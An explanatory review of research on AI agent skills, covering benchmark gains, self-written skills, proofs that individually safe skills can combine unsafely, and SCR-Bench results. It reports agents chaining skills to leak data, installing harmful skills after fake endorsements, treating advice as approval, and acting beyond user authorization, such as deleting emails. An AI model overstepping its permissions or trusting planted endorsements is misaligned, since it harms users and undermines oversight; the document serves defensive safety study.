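| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, with a free choice | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| A search over public and curated skills | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
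| A search over public skills only | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

When the models could search only public skills, Claude kept 3 points of its original 20-point gain, and the other two models did slightly worse than with no skills. The paper's explanation is that stronger models are better at ignoring irrelevant skills. The other two models' small losses could also be due to chance.

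Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general benchmark of computer tasks, gives a fairer test because nobody chose its tasks with skills in mind. Searching the public collection raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7% to 61.4% and Kimi's from 46.6% to 50.6%, but Qwen's fell from 44.7% to 44.2%. The gains from a large public library therefore seem small and limited to some agents, though a well-matched skill can help a lot.

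A relevant skill isn't always useful. *Demystifying Agent Skills* reports that agents can fail with the correct skill and benefit from a merely related one. Cheng and colleagues compared alternative skills for the same 23 tasks and found that, in 23% of cases, a lower-ranked skill did better than the one search had ranked most relevant. Ranking the candidates by whether they supported the operations the task required raised the top-ranked skill's pass rate by 4.35 to 5.80 points.

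Even curated skills sometimes hurt performance. In SkillsBench, they lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. Some of these skills led agents to follow a complex procedure when a simpler one would have worked. The effect also depends on the model and agent software. Cheng and colleagues ran the same 87 tasks with nine combinations of the two, and on 32 of the tasks the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others.

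More instruction isn't always better. In SkillsBench, tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. Tasks with the longest skill documents gained only 0.7 points, but there were just five of them. These comparisons involve different tasks, so they don't prove that cutting a long skill would improve it.

*SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that nearly all tests use agents with no memories from earlier work, whereas agents in everyday use often have them. Its design compares agents with no skill, a curated skill, or a skill chosen automatically from an installed library, each with and without memory. It has no published results yet.

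### When agents write their own skills

Skills that agents write for themselves have had mixed results. Voyager's self-written functions helped it in Minecraft, but in the latest version of SkillsBench such skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 points for Claude Code, 11.3 for Codex and 11.5 for Gemini CLI. The loss in the February version was only 1.3 points, but *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) explains that scores from different versions aren't directly comparable, because the two versions share only 79 tasks and some of those changed. The larger loss therefore doesn't show that agents got worse at writing skills.

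Feedback probably explains the difference from Voyager. Voyager ran each new function in the game, used any errors to revise it, and stored it only once it worked. In SkillsBench, one session wrote skills for a task, with instructions not to solve it, and a fresh session then tried to solve the task using those skills. The first session got no feedback on whether the skills worked.

In a SkillsBench task about a 3D scan, the agent mistakenly wrote that the coordinates were in millimetres and built a thousandfold conversion into a script. Both later runs used the script and reported a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption. Running the script on one object of known mass would have exposed the error.

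Jiang and colleagues likewise conclude that self-written skills depend on a narrow domain and automatic verification. SKILL-DISCO and Skill-V are consistent with this, since both test new or revised skills before accepting them. Many office tasks, such as preparing an expenses report, have no such quick test.

Faulty content is only part of the problem in SkillsBench. Li and colleagues examined 12 runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, and in 10 of them the agent never opened the skills it had written. An unopened skill shouldn't lower the pass rate by 11 points, so much of the loss for these two agents remains unexplained. In one Claude Code run, the agent produced a correct answer while writing a skill, but it spent the rest of the run on the skill and never submitted the answer.

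Agents can sometimes improve skills without an outside check. Liu and colleagues let agents attempt a task, judge their own work and rewrite the skills they had found. When the search included curated skills, this raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% but lowered Kimi's from 33.5% to 26.7%. Without curated skills, Claude's pass rate stayed at about 38%. They conclude that rewriting helps more when the skills are already good, and adds little new knowledge. Some of Claude's gain may also come from the practice attempt.

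Automatic checks can pass a skill that would be of little use for another task. The clearest success among the self-written skills in SkillsBench came from an agent that had inspected the task's files and listed the exact page elements the test would examine.

A check that a skill works can also miss harm it causes. For example, an agent that writes its own posting skill and keeps it because the test messages arrived has tested only whether the skill delivers messages. Skills refined on harmless tasks can also make an agent more likely to take unsafe actions.

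## Why safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole

The reviewer who approved the expenses skill and the posting skill was right about each, yet an agent that has both could post the contents of someone's receipts. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some harms need two capabilities together. To post a clinic bill to the team's chat, an agent has to be able to read the bill and to send a message.
2. A per-skill check looks for both capabilities in a single skill.
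3. During a session, an agent can use the capabilities of every skill it has installed.
4. Two skills can therefore pass the check separately, although an agent with both of them can cause the harm.

Let *Cap(s)* be the set of capabilities of skill *s*, and suppose the check flags anything that has both file reading and network sending:

| What the reviewer inspects | Capabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|
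| Expenses skill | {file reading} | Passes |
| Posting skill | {network sending} | Passes |
| A session with both | {file reading, network sending} | Flagged |

Every row uses the same rule, so the reviewer can keep the same definition of danger and change only what they inspect. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with skills from the ClawHub registry. One of its cases closely resembles the invented one, pairing a finance skill that reads expenses files with a productivity skill that uses the network.

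Their policy covers eight capabilities and forbids ten combinations of them. A skill counts as safe if it does not contain a forbidden combination by itself, even if it is malicious or badly written. The expenses skill would fail this check because it writes a report and runs a script, and the policy forbids combining writing files with starting programs. A version that only read receipts would pass.

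### Rules that need all their inputs

Spera (2026) formalizes the argument in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. An agent starts with a set of capabilities, and rules determine which others it can gain. Each rule has a set of inputs and a set of outputs, and it fires only when all its inputs are present. In Spera's example, an agent that books a trip to Paris can issue an itinerary only once it can book both the flight and the hotel.

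The closure of a capability set *K*, written *cl(K)*, is everything the agent can reach from *K*. The computation starts with *K*, adds the outputs of every rule whose inputs are all present, and repeats this step until nothing new appears. *K* is safe when *cl(K)* contains nothing from *F*, the set of forbidden outcomes.

Spera's counterexample has three elements and one rule. Let *u₁* be file reading, *u₂* network sending and *f* the forbidden outcome, a leak of private information. The rule is *{u₁, u₂} → {f}*. Then

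*cl({u₁}) = {u₁}*

*cl({u₂}) = {u₂}*

*cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}*

The first two sets are each safe but their union is not, so combining two safe sets does not always give a safe one.

The proof is very short, which Spera regards as a strength, because designing each component more carefully can't remove the problem. That seems right, as long as the components keep their capabilities. Spera also concedes that the mathematics isn't new. The same failure occurs in formal logic and in Petri nets, which model processes that run side by side, and security researchers have studied it for decades. The counterexample identifies the source of the failure more precisely than the table above.

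### When every rule has one input

Some harms need only one capability. An agent that can delete files can destroy the receipts without a second skill. If every rule involves only one capability, combining safe sets of skills is always safe.

To prove it, suppose that *K* and *M* are safe and that every rule has exactly one input. Let *J* be everything reachable from either set alone:

*J = cl(K) ∪ cl(M)*

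*J* contains all of *K ∪ M*. If a rule *{u} → W* has its input *u* in *J*, then *u* is in *cl(K)* or *cl(M)*, and whichever closure contains *u* also contains the outputs *W*. So *W* is already in *J*, and no rule can add anything to *J*. Since *cl(K ∪ M)* is the smallest set with these properties, it lies inside *J*. Neither *cl(K)* nor *cl(M)* contains anything forbidden, so *J* doesn't either, and *K ∪ M* is safe.

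With a two-input rule, the proof fails at the step about *u*, because one input may come from *cl(K)* and the other from *cl(M)*, and then neither closure has to contain the output. Spera states the one-input result only for sets whose closures don't overlap, but the proof doesn't need that condition.

Every subset of a safe set is also safe. If *M* is part of *K*, then *cl(K)* contains *M* and no rule can add to it, so *cl(M)* lies inside *cl(K)*. If *cl(K)* contains nothing forbidden, neither does *cl(M)*. In this model, uninstalling a skill therefore never makes a safe agent unsafe, and if two skills are unsafe together, every collection that includes them is unsafe too.

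A set of skills can be unsafe even if every pair in it is safe, so checking every pair isn't always enough. Suppose a fraudulent bank transfer needs a saved password, the code that the bank sends by text message, and access to the bank's website. Three skills might supply one each. Any two of them would be safe together, but an agent with all three would have everything it needs to make the transfer.

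Two other claims in Spera's paper are mistaken. The first is that the gain from adding a capability never grows as the set grows, a property called submodularity. But in the paper's own counterexample, adding *u₂* to an empty set gains one element, while adding it to *{u₁}* gains two, *u₂* and *f*. The second claim is that recognising a minimally unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would make it as hard as many problems with no known fast solution. A set is minimally unsafe if it is unsafe but becomes safe when any one element is removed. Testing a set *K* for this takes only |*K*| + 1 fast closure computations, one for *K* itself and one for *K* without each of its elements, so the claim could be true only if P = NP. Neither error affects the results proved above.

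### Capabilities the agent already has

The argument assumes that skills bring capabilities with them. Often they don't. A SKILL.md package may be nothing but text, and text can't open a file. The agent's own tools do that, and they may have been there all along. The set that matters is therefore

*K = Cap(runtime) ∪ Cap(s₁) ∪ … ∪ Cap(sₙ)*

where *Cap(runtime)* is what the agent can do with no skills installed. The effect of adding the expenses skill and the posting skill depends on this first term:

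| What the agent can do without skills | Effect of installing both |
|---|---|
| Neither read files nor send messages | The leak becomes possible only with both skills |
| Read files | The posting skill makes the leak possible by itself |
| Read files and send messages | The leak was already possible |

Only the first row fits the argument exactly. In the second row, the agent can already read the user's files, and installing the posting skill connects it to the chat service. A reviewer looking at one skill at a time could catch this case by checking the posting skill together with the agent's built-in tools.

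The third row describes many coding agents, which have a command line with network access before anyone installs a skill. It also describes Wang and colleagues' experiments with Claude models. The models had one tool for running commands and another for reading files, and they received the skills only as text in the prompt, so no pair of skills could have made a new action possible.

Skills still matter in an agent that already has broad capabilities, because they direct how it uses them. An agent with a command line could in principle post a receipt to the team's chat, but it would need a reason to do so, the right address and probably a password. A posting skill supplies the reason and the address, and makes posting a routine step. If the skill comes with a password or access token, it also gives the agent new access. Two safe text-only skills therefore usually don't make a new harm possible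 in a powerful agent, though they may make an existing one more likely. A theorem about closures can't establish that increase in likelihood.

### Whether the session is shared

Pooling capabilities also requires that the agent can use the skills together. Wang and colleagues assume that the agent can use every installed skill in one session, which they call "a common worst-case abstraction" rather than a description of every product. A runtime can keep skills in separate sessions, restrict which network addresses each may contact, or prompt the user for approval before data moves from a file-reading skill to a network skill.

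Running the expenses skill in a separate session does not protect the receipts if only the context windows are separate. If the skill saves its report in a folder that the posting session can read, that session can still get the receipts' contents.

Spera also assumes that capabilities persist, so an agent that has gained one keeps it. Real permissions can expire, as a skill's advance approvals do in Claude Code, but withdrawing a permission does not remove the information the agent obtained with it. If the runtime withdraws file access as soon as the expenses report is finished, the agent can no longer open receipts, but the text of every receipt it has opened is still in its context window, and the agent could include it in a post.

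The closure also ignores order. If the agent posts the update before it reads the receipts, it can't have included them. But the capability set is the same in either order, so the model still marks it as unsafe.

### Skills that make an agent more careful

In Spera's model, adding a capability can only enlarge what the agent can reach, because no rule has a condition such as "unless the agent asks the owner first". If a third skill told the agent to ask before posting anything from a private file, the model's result would not change, since the agent would still be able to read and send. This is reasonable for describing what the agent *could* do but too pessimistic for predicting what it will do.

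Even ordinary skills may make an agent more cautious. Wang and colleagues gave six models the same harmful request, to download a program and run it, and changed only which skills were in the prompt. They tested each model three times per condition. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with two unrelated skills, and 11 of 18 with a pair whose combined capabilities matched the request. With either skill from that pair alone, they complied in 11 or 12 of 18.

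In this test, the "empty" set of skills was the most dangerous. Perhaps the request looked stranger next to instructions for notes and calendars. If safety means refusing harmful requests, a subset of a safe set need not be safe. The evidence is thin, with 18 trials per condition. The models also had no tools, so the counts record only what they agreed to do in writing. Wang and colleagues also warn against assuming that Claude models would behave the same way. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that the risky pair itself prompted the harm.

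### From possible to likely

A closure gives only a yes or a no, so it doesn't distinguish a leak that would happen every Friday from one that would require an unlikely series of mistakes. Spera leaves a version with probabilities to future work.

Models with the same reachable set can behave very differently. In their experiments with tools, Wang and colleagues gave three Claude models the same request to download and run a program, with the same three pairs of skills, for nine trials per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued commands to download and run the program in all nine trials. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in the other, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. The trials recorded which commands the models issued, not whether a program arrived and ran.

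Capability labels are also coarse. "File reading" covers both a folder of clinic bills and a folder of public press releases, and the closure treats them alike. When Wang and colleagues had a person review a sample of the combinations their scanner flagged, only about a fifth were real risks.

A closure is therefore more informative when it does not include the forbidden outcome. In that case, if the rules and capability labels are complete, no prompt or model error can cause the outcome. If the outcome is reachable, someone still has to estimate how likely it is. Even a small probability may matter for an agent that works every day. As a hypothetical example, if each session had an independent 1% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in 250 sessions would be 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%.

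### Two older cases

In the 1980s, researchers met the problem in computer systems that handle both secret and public information. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that noninterference, roughly the requirement that secret activity must not affect what the public sees, can fail when two systems that satisfy it are connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) gives an example for a similar property. One system receives and sends secret signals, then publicly announces "stop", followed by "odd" or "even" according to how many secret signals there have been. An observer learns nothing about the signals it received, because it may have sent an extra one at any time and changed the count. A second system does the same, but takes "stop" as an input. When the two are connected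 so that each receives the secret signals the other sends, both count the same exchanged signals, and they must agree if no other secret signals arrive. If one announces "odd" and the other "even", the observer knows that at least one secret signal came from outside. This differs from the case of the two skills because neither system supplies a capability that the other lacks. The secret leaks because the connection removes the uncertainty that had protected it.

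Android phones offer a closer parallel. Each app runs in its own sandbox and needs permission for actions such as reading contacts or using the internet, but apps can also pass messages to each other. Blasco, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe how an app with access to sensitive data can hand it to another app that has internet access. According to *Android Inter-App Communication Threats and Detection Techniques* (2016), the system doesn't check whether an app that reaches a protected resource through another app has itself requested permission for it. Blasco and colleagues extract each app's permissions and communications, then apply logical rules to find sets of apps that could collude. Only those sets go on to a slower analysis that traces the data. In *Android Collusive Data Leaks with Flow-sensitive DIALDroid Dataset*, Bosu, Liu and colleagues searched 110,150 real apps for data flows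 of this kind. Two Android apps need a channel between them, which an analyst can look for in their code, but skills in the same session already share a context window, and whether anything passes between them depends on what the language model writes.

### When per-skill checks are enough

Checking skills one at a time works for any harm that a single skill can cause, as the one-input proof shows. A reviewer who finds a script that deletes the user's files, or one that reads passwords and uploads them, doesn't need to know what else is installed. These checks are worthwhile even if they can't cover combinations.

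They can also cover combinations if they are strict enough. Suppose a company approves file-reading skills but rejects every skill that can send data over the network. No collection of approved skills can then complete the rule *{u₁, u₂} → {f}*, because *u₂* is always missing. This holds only if the agent has no sending tool of its own and its other capabilities can't be combined to do the same thing. Permission to run any command, for instance, usually includes a way to reach the network. Anthropic's programming interface imposes this kind of limit by giving skills no network access. The drawback is that a posting skill needs a separate sending tool from the developer.

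Research on secret and public information found another way to make checking the components sufficient, which is to require a stronger property of each one. Brackin and colleagues use a property called restrictiveness. Roughly, it requires that a secret input not change any part of a system's state that affects its later public behaviour. The system that takes "stop" as an input is not restrictive, because a secret signal just before "stop" changes what it announces. Connecting two restrictive systems produces another restrictive system.

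Whether a combination is safe also depends on how its parts are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference survives when systems are connected without feedback, meaning that nothing a system sends out can return to it, even indirectly. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that one-way chains generally preserve a family of related properties, while feedback generally doesn't. An ordinary agent session is full of feedback, since the result of every tool call goes back into the prompt and can affect every later call. A design closer to a one-way chain would run the expenses skill in a sealed session and pass a single fixed-format result to the posting skill, with nothing sent back.

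A reviewer of that design could again inspect the skills separately, but the expenses skill's list of capabilities would no longer be enough. The reviewer would have to establish that nothing private can appear in the result the skill hands over, whatever the receipts contain. People can sometimes prove such things for ordinary software. *Compositional BD Security* (Bauereiss and Popescu, 2026) presents computer-checked theorems that extend security proofs from components to the whole system, and researchers have used the theorems to verify a distributed social media platform. The proofs start from an exact description of how each component behaves. Someone could write that description for a script that returns one total, but nobody has one for a language model that reads forty receipts and then writes a friendly update for the team.

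## How harm passes from one skill to the next

Installing the expenses skill and the posting skill together makes it possible for an agent to post someone's clinic bill, but the bill won't reach the team's chat unless something from the first skill affects how the agent uses the second. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, describe three ways this can happen. In capability flow, one skill finds a target and another acts on it. In trust transfer, one skill vouches for something and the agent becomes less careful about a later step. In authorization confusion, the agent treats one skill's advice as permission to act. Their benchmark, SCR-Bench, tests all three. (SCR stands for skill composition risk.)

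### Paths that depend on the task

Xie and colleagues represent an agent's skills as a graph. An arrow runs from skill *s* to skill *s′* if something *s* produces can affect the input to *s′*, the agent's decision to use *s′*, or the agent's judgement about *s′*. It might be a file name, a security verdict or a change to a folder, so neither skill has to call the other. A composition path *p* is a sequence of skills that follows the arrows.

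The arrows depend on the task and on what has already happened in the session. If the user asks for an expenses report and then an office party announcement in the same session, the receipts are still in the context window when the agent writes the post, so an arrow connects the two skills. There is no arrow if the user asks for the announcement in a new session. The relations in a skill library, such as the dependencies that SkillOps records, stay the same whatever the user asks for.

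In a given context, the risk of a path is

*r(p) = a(p) × q(p)*

where *a(p)* is the chance that the agent takes the path and *q(p)* is the chance that the path, once taken, ends in harm. Suppose the agent draws on the receipts for 10% of its team updates, and 2% of those updates reveal something private. Then *r(p)* = 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, or one leak in every 500 updates. Splitting the risk this way is useful because safeguards act on different factors. Running the expenses skill in a sealed session lowers *a(p)*, while removing names and card numbers from every post lowers *q(p)*.

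In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) draw an arrow from one skill to another only if their file formats match, the agent can see the first skill's output, and the agent can supply the second skill's input. One audit skill writes its results to a local log that the agent never sees, so it passes nothing on. Another skill needs an access token that the agent can't provide, so no other skill's output can trigger it. Among 1,062 popular skills from the ClawHub registry, only 1.48% of the output-input pairs with compatible types met the paper's conditions for a handoff.

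### Adding up many small risks

Even if each path carries little risk, an agent with many skills has many possible paths. Xie and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one of *N* paths leads to harm as

*1 − (1 − r)ᴺ*

where *r* is the average risk per path. Twenty skills give 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, since each pair counts once in each direction. With *r* = 0.001, the formula gives 1 − 0.999³⁸⁰, or about 32%. Fifty skills give 2,450 pairs and a figure of about 91%.

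Xie and colleagues call this a way of accounting for risk "rather than an independence claim about real failures". This matters because failures can cluster, just as wrong activations do. If each of the 380 pairs has a risk of exactly 0.1%, the overall risk could be anywhere from 0.1%, if all the pairs fail in the same sessions, to 38%, if no two ever do. The formula's 32% is close to the top of that range, so the real figure could be far lower.

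*r* is also unlikely to stay the same as a library grows. An agent preparing an expenses report uses two or three skills, so *a(p)* is practically zero for most pairs, and a new skill mostly adds more such pairs. Longer paths do not necessarily lead to more harm either. *CompoSkill* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often risky paths form separately from how often they end in harm, and found that harm became rarer once a path had more than three skills.

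In *CoSA*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) added a few randomly chosen public skills to libraries of 49 to 73 skills. Contrary to the formula, the share of runs in which the agent broke the task's rules fell from 31.9% to 26.4%. They drew only one random set of skills, so this doesn't show that extra skills make agents safer. But it suggests using the formula only as a reminder that the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of skills, not as a forecast.

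### Capability flow

Suppose the expenses skill finds a clinic bill among the receipts, and a file-sharing skill shares whichever file the agent names with the whole company. Each skill does an ordinary job, but if the agent names the bill that the first skill found, the second makes it visible to everyone at the company.

Zheng and colleagues observed something similar when they tested real public recruiting skills with invented candidates. One skill gathered material about a candidate, a second turned it into a report, and a third sent the resulting packet to an outside partner. The packet still contained internal review conclusions and a note about an exception to the pay band. The third skill did its stated job and couldn't have collected this information itself. The second skill had kept the restricted details and put them in a format that the third could send.

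SCR-Bench has 150 cases of capability flow. Each pairs a read-only skill that finds a target with a skill that can act on one, for example by changing access permissions, controlling a device or scheduling a task. Xie and colleagues ran each case five times per model in each of five conditions: a control, each skill alone, both skills with a neutral request, and both skills with explicit instructions to find a target and act on it. An attack succeeds only if the first skill finds a target and the second makes a change that affects that same target; describing a harmful action is not enough.

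Averaged over nine models, the success rate was 0% in the control and with the discovery skill alone, 1.4% with the action skill alone, and 33.6% with both skills and a neutral request. The average hides enormous differences:

| Model | Action skill alone | Both skills, neutral request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5% | 91.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3% | 30.0% |
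| GLM-5 | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% |

For the two Claude models, adding the discovery skill didn't increase harm at all.

Explicit instructions raised the average only from 33.6% to 35.9%. This suggests that most models that would complete the path found it without being told. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.7% even with the path spelled out, so its low score probably reflects refusal more than a failure to notice the connection.

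The scoring rule produces part of the gap between 33.6% and almost zero. To succeed, the agent must act on a target that the discovery skill found. An agent with only one of the two skills lacks a skill either for finding the target or for acting on it. Both single-skill conditions would therefore score near zero even for a model that readily carried out harmful tasks.

A better comparison would give the agent only the action skill and have the user name the target. If models went ahead just as often, the discovery skill would only be saving the user a search. This is plausible, because in a control by Wang and colleagues, models complied with a harmful request most often when they had no skills. The differences between models are more informative than the gap between conditions, because every model was scored by the same rule.

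Zheng and colleagues made a fairer comparison using existing ClawHub skills. They wrote 60 tasks and ran each one with several skills and again with just one of them. They counted any breach of the task's policy, such as sending restricted information to an unauthorized recipient, even if no skill had acted on another's output. Agents broke the policy in 41 of the 60 tasks with several skills and in 5 with one. They completed 55 tasks in both conditions, so failure to do the work doesn't explain the lower count with one skill.

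Part of this gap may still come from removing the skill that would have broken the rule. Zheng and colleagues also chose combinations they suspected would conflict, and their requests could name the skills to use. The result is good evidence that ordinary public skills can conflict, but it doesn't show how often they do in everyday use.

A path that seems possible in theory may also fail in practice. Li, Fu and colleagues tested 612 paths that met their handoff conditions, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 in three agents. They planted misleading text in content that the first skill read and gave each path two attempts. On average, 79.2% of the paths led to the predicted harm at least once. With GLM-5.1, the figure was 85.6%, compared with 16.5% to 18.2% for random samples of paths that other methods had matched by risk label or data type alone. These rates are for agents under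 attack, and would presumably be far lower if the inbox or web page were harmless.

### Trust transfer

Suppose the user wants a currency converter from a public registry. A review skill checks one and reports that it is safe, so the agent installs it. The review skill installs nothing itself, but its report changes the agent's decision, so if the converter is harmful, the report helped get it installed.

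Xie and colleagues tested this in a simulated marketplace. Five models each faced 401 decisions about installing a harmful skill without an endorsement, and 401 after a security or review skill had endorsed it:

| Model | Installed without endorsement | Installed after endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 100% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.5% | 97.8% |
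| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 25.2% |
| Average | 1.1% | 83.9% |

The models could have installed the skill without an endorsement but almost always declined, so the low rates in the first column come from the models' choices, not the scoring rule. This makes trust transfer the clearest case in SCR-Bench of one skill's output changing what an agent does next.

The table also shows that resistance to one mechanism doesn't imply resistance to another. Claude Opus 4.5 never completed a capability-flow path after a neutral request, but it installed the endorsed skill every time. A company that chose a model based only on the first test could overlook this second vulnerability.

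But the agents may have behaved reasonably, since people use a security reviewer so that its verdict will affect what gets installed. In these trials the verdict was always wrong, so an agent that ignored every review would have scored perfectly, but the same agent would do worse wherever reviews are usually right. A test that mixed accurate and mistaken reviews would show whether agents can tell when to trust an endorsement.

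This mechanism is also a weaker example than capability flow of how safe skills can combine unsafely. The skill on offer was harmful in itself, so a reliable per-skill check would have caught it. The review failed, and the agent had no second check.

Proving who issued a verdict may not help much. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) examines systems in which one agent, the orchestrator, delegates work to others and sees a label stating each one's identity. Even when another agent contradicted a risky response, the orchestrator acted on that response in 72.0% of cases on average. Certifying the labels as genuine made the risky ones more credible, while hiding the labels was the most consistent defence. The paper studied agents, but the problem also applies to skills, because a genuine signature shows only who wrote a review, and the review can still be wrong.

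### Authorization confusion

A third kind of error is treating an assessment as permission. Suppose a policy skill checks a £900 hotel bill and reports that the bill is documented and the risk acceptable. The agent then tells a payment skill that the expense is approved, although the policy skill only assessed the bill and no manager has approved it.

Zheng and colleagues found a real case of this among their recruiting tasks. One skill assessed how well a candidate suited a role, a second recommended a final interview, and a third could update the company's records. The agent treated the recommendation as sufficient grounds and moved the candidate to the final interview stage, although the system's log showed no valid authorization. The user had asked the agent to synchronize the candidate's stage, so the agent had some reason to think the update was wanted. This ambiguity is probably common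 in office work, where people often ask for a result without saying who must approve it.

SCR-Bench tests authorization confusion with 118 decisions in areas such as finance, privacy, hiring and operational safety. Ten models decided whether to approve risky requests, with five trials per case in each condition. Xie and colleagues varied what was in the context beforehand. They also report a separate analysis of the 52 cases that met a stricter standard for one of the conditions:

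| What the agent had in its context | Fixed path between two skills | Risky approvals, 118 cases | Risky approvals, 52 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated material | No | 15.7% | 14.6% |
| A related task description | No | 27.0% | 35.1% |
| Plain findings from an advisory skill | Yes | – | 18.4% |
| Stronger advice, but no formal approval | Yes | 34.0% | 39.6% |

On the 118 cases, the rate of risky approvals rose from 15.7% to 27.0% to 34.0%. Kimi-K2 was the most affected, with its rate rising from 47.3% to 81.9% to 88.4%. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 2.9% to 10.2% to 17.6%. GPT-5.4 approved slightly fewer risky requests with either kind of added context than with unrelated material.

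The paper's abstract reports a 71.8% increase, which is the relative rise from 15.7% to 27.0%, or 11.3 percentage points. More importantly, the 27.0% condition contains only an ordinary description of a related task, with no advisory skill and no specified path from one skill to another. The increase shows that relevant context makes models more likely to approve a risky request, but it doesn't isolate the effect of combining skills.

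The smaller analysis shows more clearly that passing information from one skill to another was not enough to make the models confuse advice with permission. When an advisory skill supplied plain findings, the rate of risky approvals was 18.4%, compared with 35.1% for related context with no advisor. The rate was lower for all ten models, and for four of them it was also lower than with unrelated material. Perhaps the list of facts gave the models reasons to refuse.

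The wording of the advice seems to matter more. Between the last two rows of the table, the path stays the same but the advisory skill's language becomes stronger, and risky approvals rise from 18.4% to 39.6%. This tests authorization confusion better than the abstract's comparison does, because both conditions use an advisory skill and neither includes formal approval. The result suggests that a policy skill should report that "the receipt matches the booking" without giving a verdict on whether the company should pay.

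SCR-Bench simulates all of its files, services, schedules, marketplace and approvals, so no trial had real consequences. The simulation let Xie and colleagues record exactly what changed, which is more reliable than judging a model by what it writes, but they acknowledge that it leaves out the runtime policies and operational noise of real systems. A product that asks users before every installation would give them a chance to stop some of these harms, but only if they read the request.

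### Results on newer models

SCR-Bench covers GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, MiniMax-M2.7, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, though not every model was run on every test. Several of the same companies now have newer models, including GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The closest later studies use different tests, so their results don't directly show whether SCR-Bench scores have improved.

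In addition to the 60 tasks described above, Zheng and colleagues ran 288 business tasks with GPT-5.6, MiniMax-M3, Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1 in three agents. The requests named no skills, so the agents chose which ones to use. With ordinary public skills, agents broke a task's policy in 35.0% of runs. The researchers then added two or three skills to each library to create new connections, and the violation rate rose to 58.5%, although every added skill had been checked individually and passed. GPT-5.6 had the lowest violation rate, but it still rose from 20.8% to 31.7%.

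The 35.0% includes violations of any kind, so it isn't the rate of harm from combining skills. The increase is more informative, because the tasks, models and permissions stayed the same. Zheng and colleagues attribute all 1,162 cases in which a compliant run became a violating one to the added skills. That seems too strong, because another 150 cases changed in the opposite direction and each task ran only once with each library, so ordinary variation probably explains some changes both ways. GPT-5 proposed the link between skills for each new violation, and a model asked to find a link will often propose one even if none exists.

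Agents also exceed their permission when no second skill is involved. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 286 tasks based on documented incidents, such as one in which a user wanted suggestions about which emails to delete and the agent deleted some. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 did something the user hadn't authorized in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In matched tasks, they did so more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high).

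Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Agents may ask more readily in tasks where the limits are easier to see, so this difference doesn't prove that asking prevents the error. The overall rate suggests that newer models still confuse being able to act with being allowed to.

Evidence on the GPT-6 generation is thinner and comes from another field. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) tested whether other people's opinions shift the accounting judgements of nine models, including GPT-6 and Claude models. None gave way significantly when a client asked for a lower estimate, but the models differed in how often they yielded to a partner or colleague in their own firm. The paper attributes this to auditing standards, which explicitly rule out a client's opinion as evidence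 but treat a partner's comments as legitimate input. If that is right, agents might confuse advice with approval less often when they have a clear rule separating the two, such as one that only a named manager can approve a bill.

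## How often skills in a public registry form risky pairs

Wang and colleagues estimated how common risky pairs are in the ClawHub registry with a method they call SkillReact. It applies the rule described earlier, flagging a pair if the skills' combined capabilities match a forbidden combination, even if each skill passes a check alone. SkillReact flagged about 22% of pairs, but when the researchers checked a sample, most of the flags were false alarms. SCR-Bench doesn't show how common risky pairs are among published skills, because Xie and colleagues chose its pairs to test particular mechanisms.

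### From 1,520 skills to 47,075 flagged pairs

Wang and colleagues tried to download all 5,128 skills that their crawler found on ClawHub and obtained 1,520. They logged 286 of the failures. When they retried those skills, 269 were available, so faults in the crawler probably explain most of the logged failures. They did not log the other 3,322. ClawHub has since grown so much that 1,520 skills would be about 2% of the records it held in August 2026.

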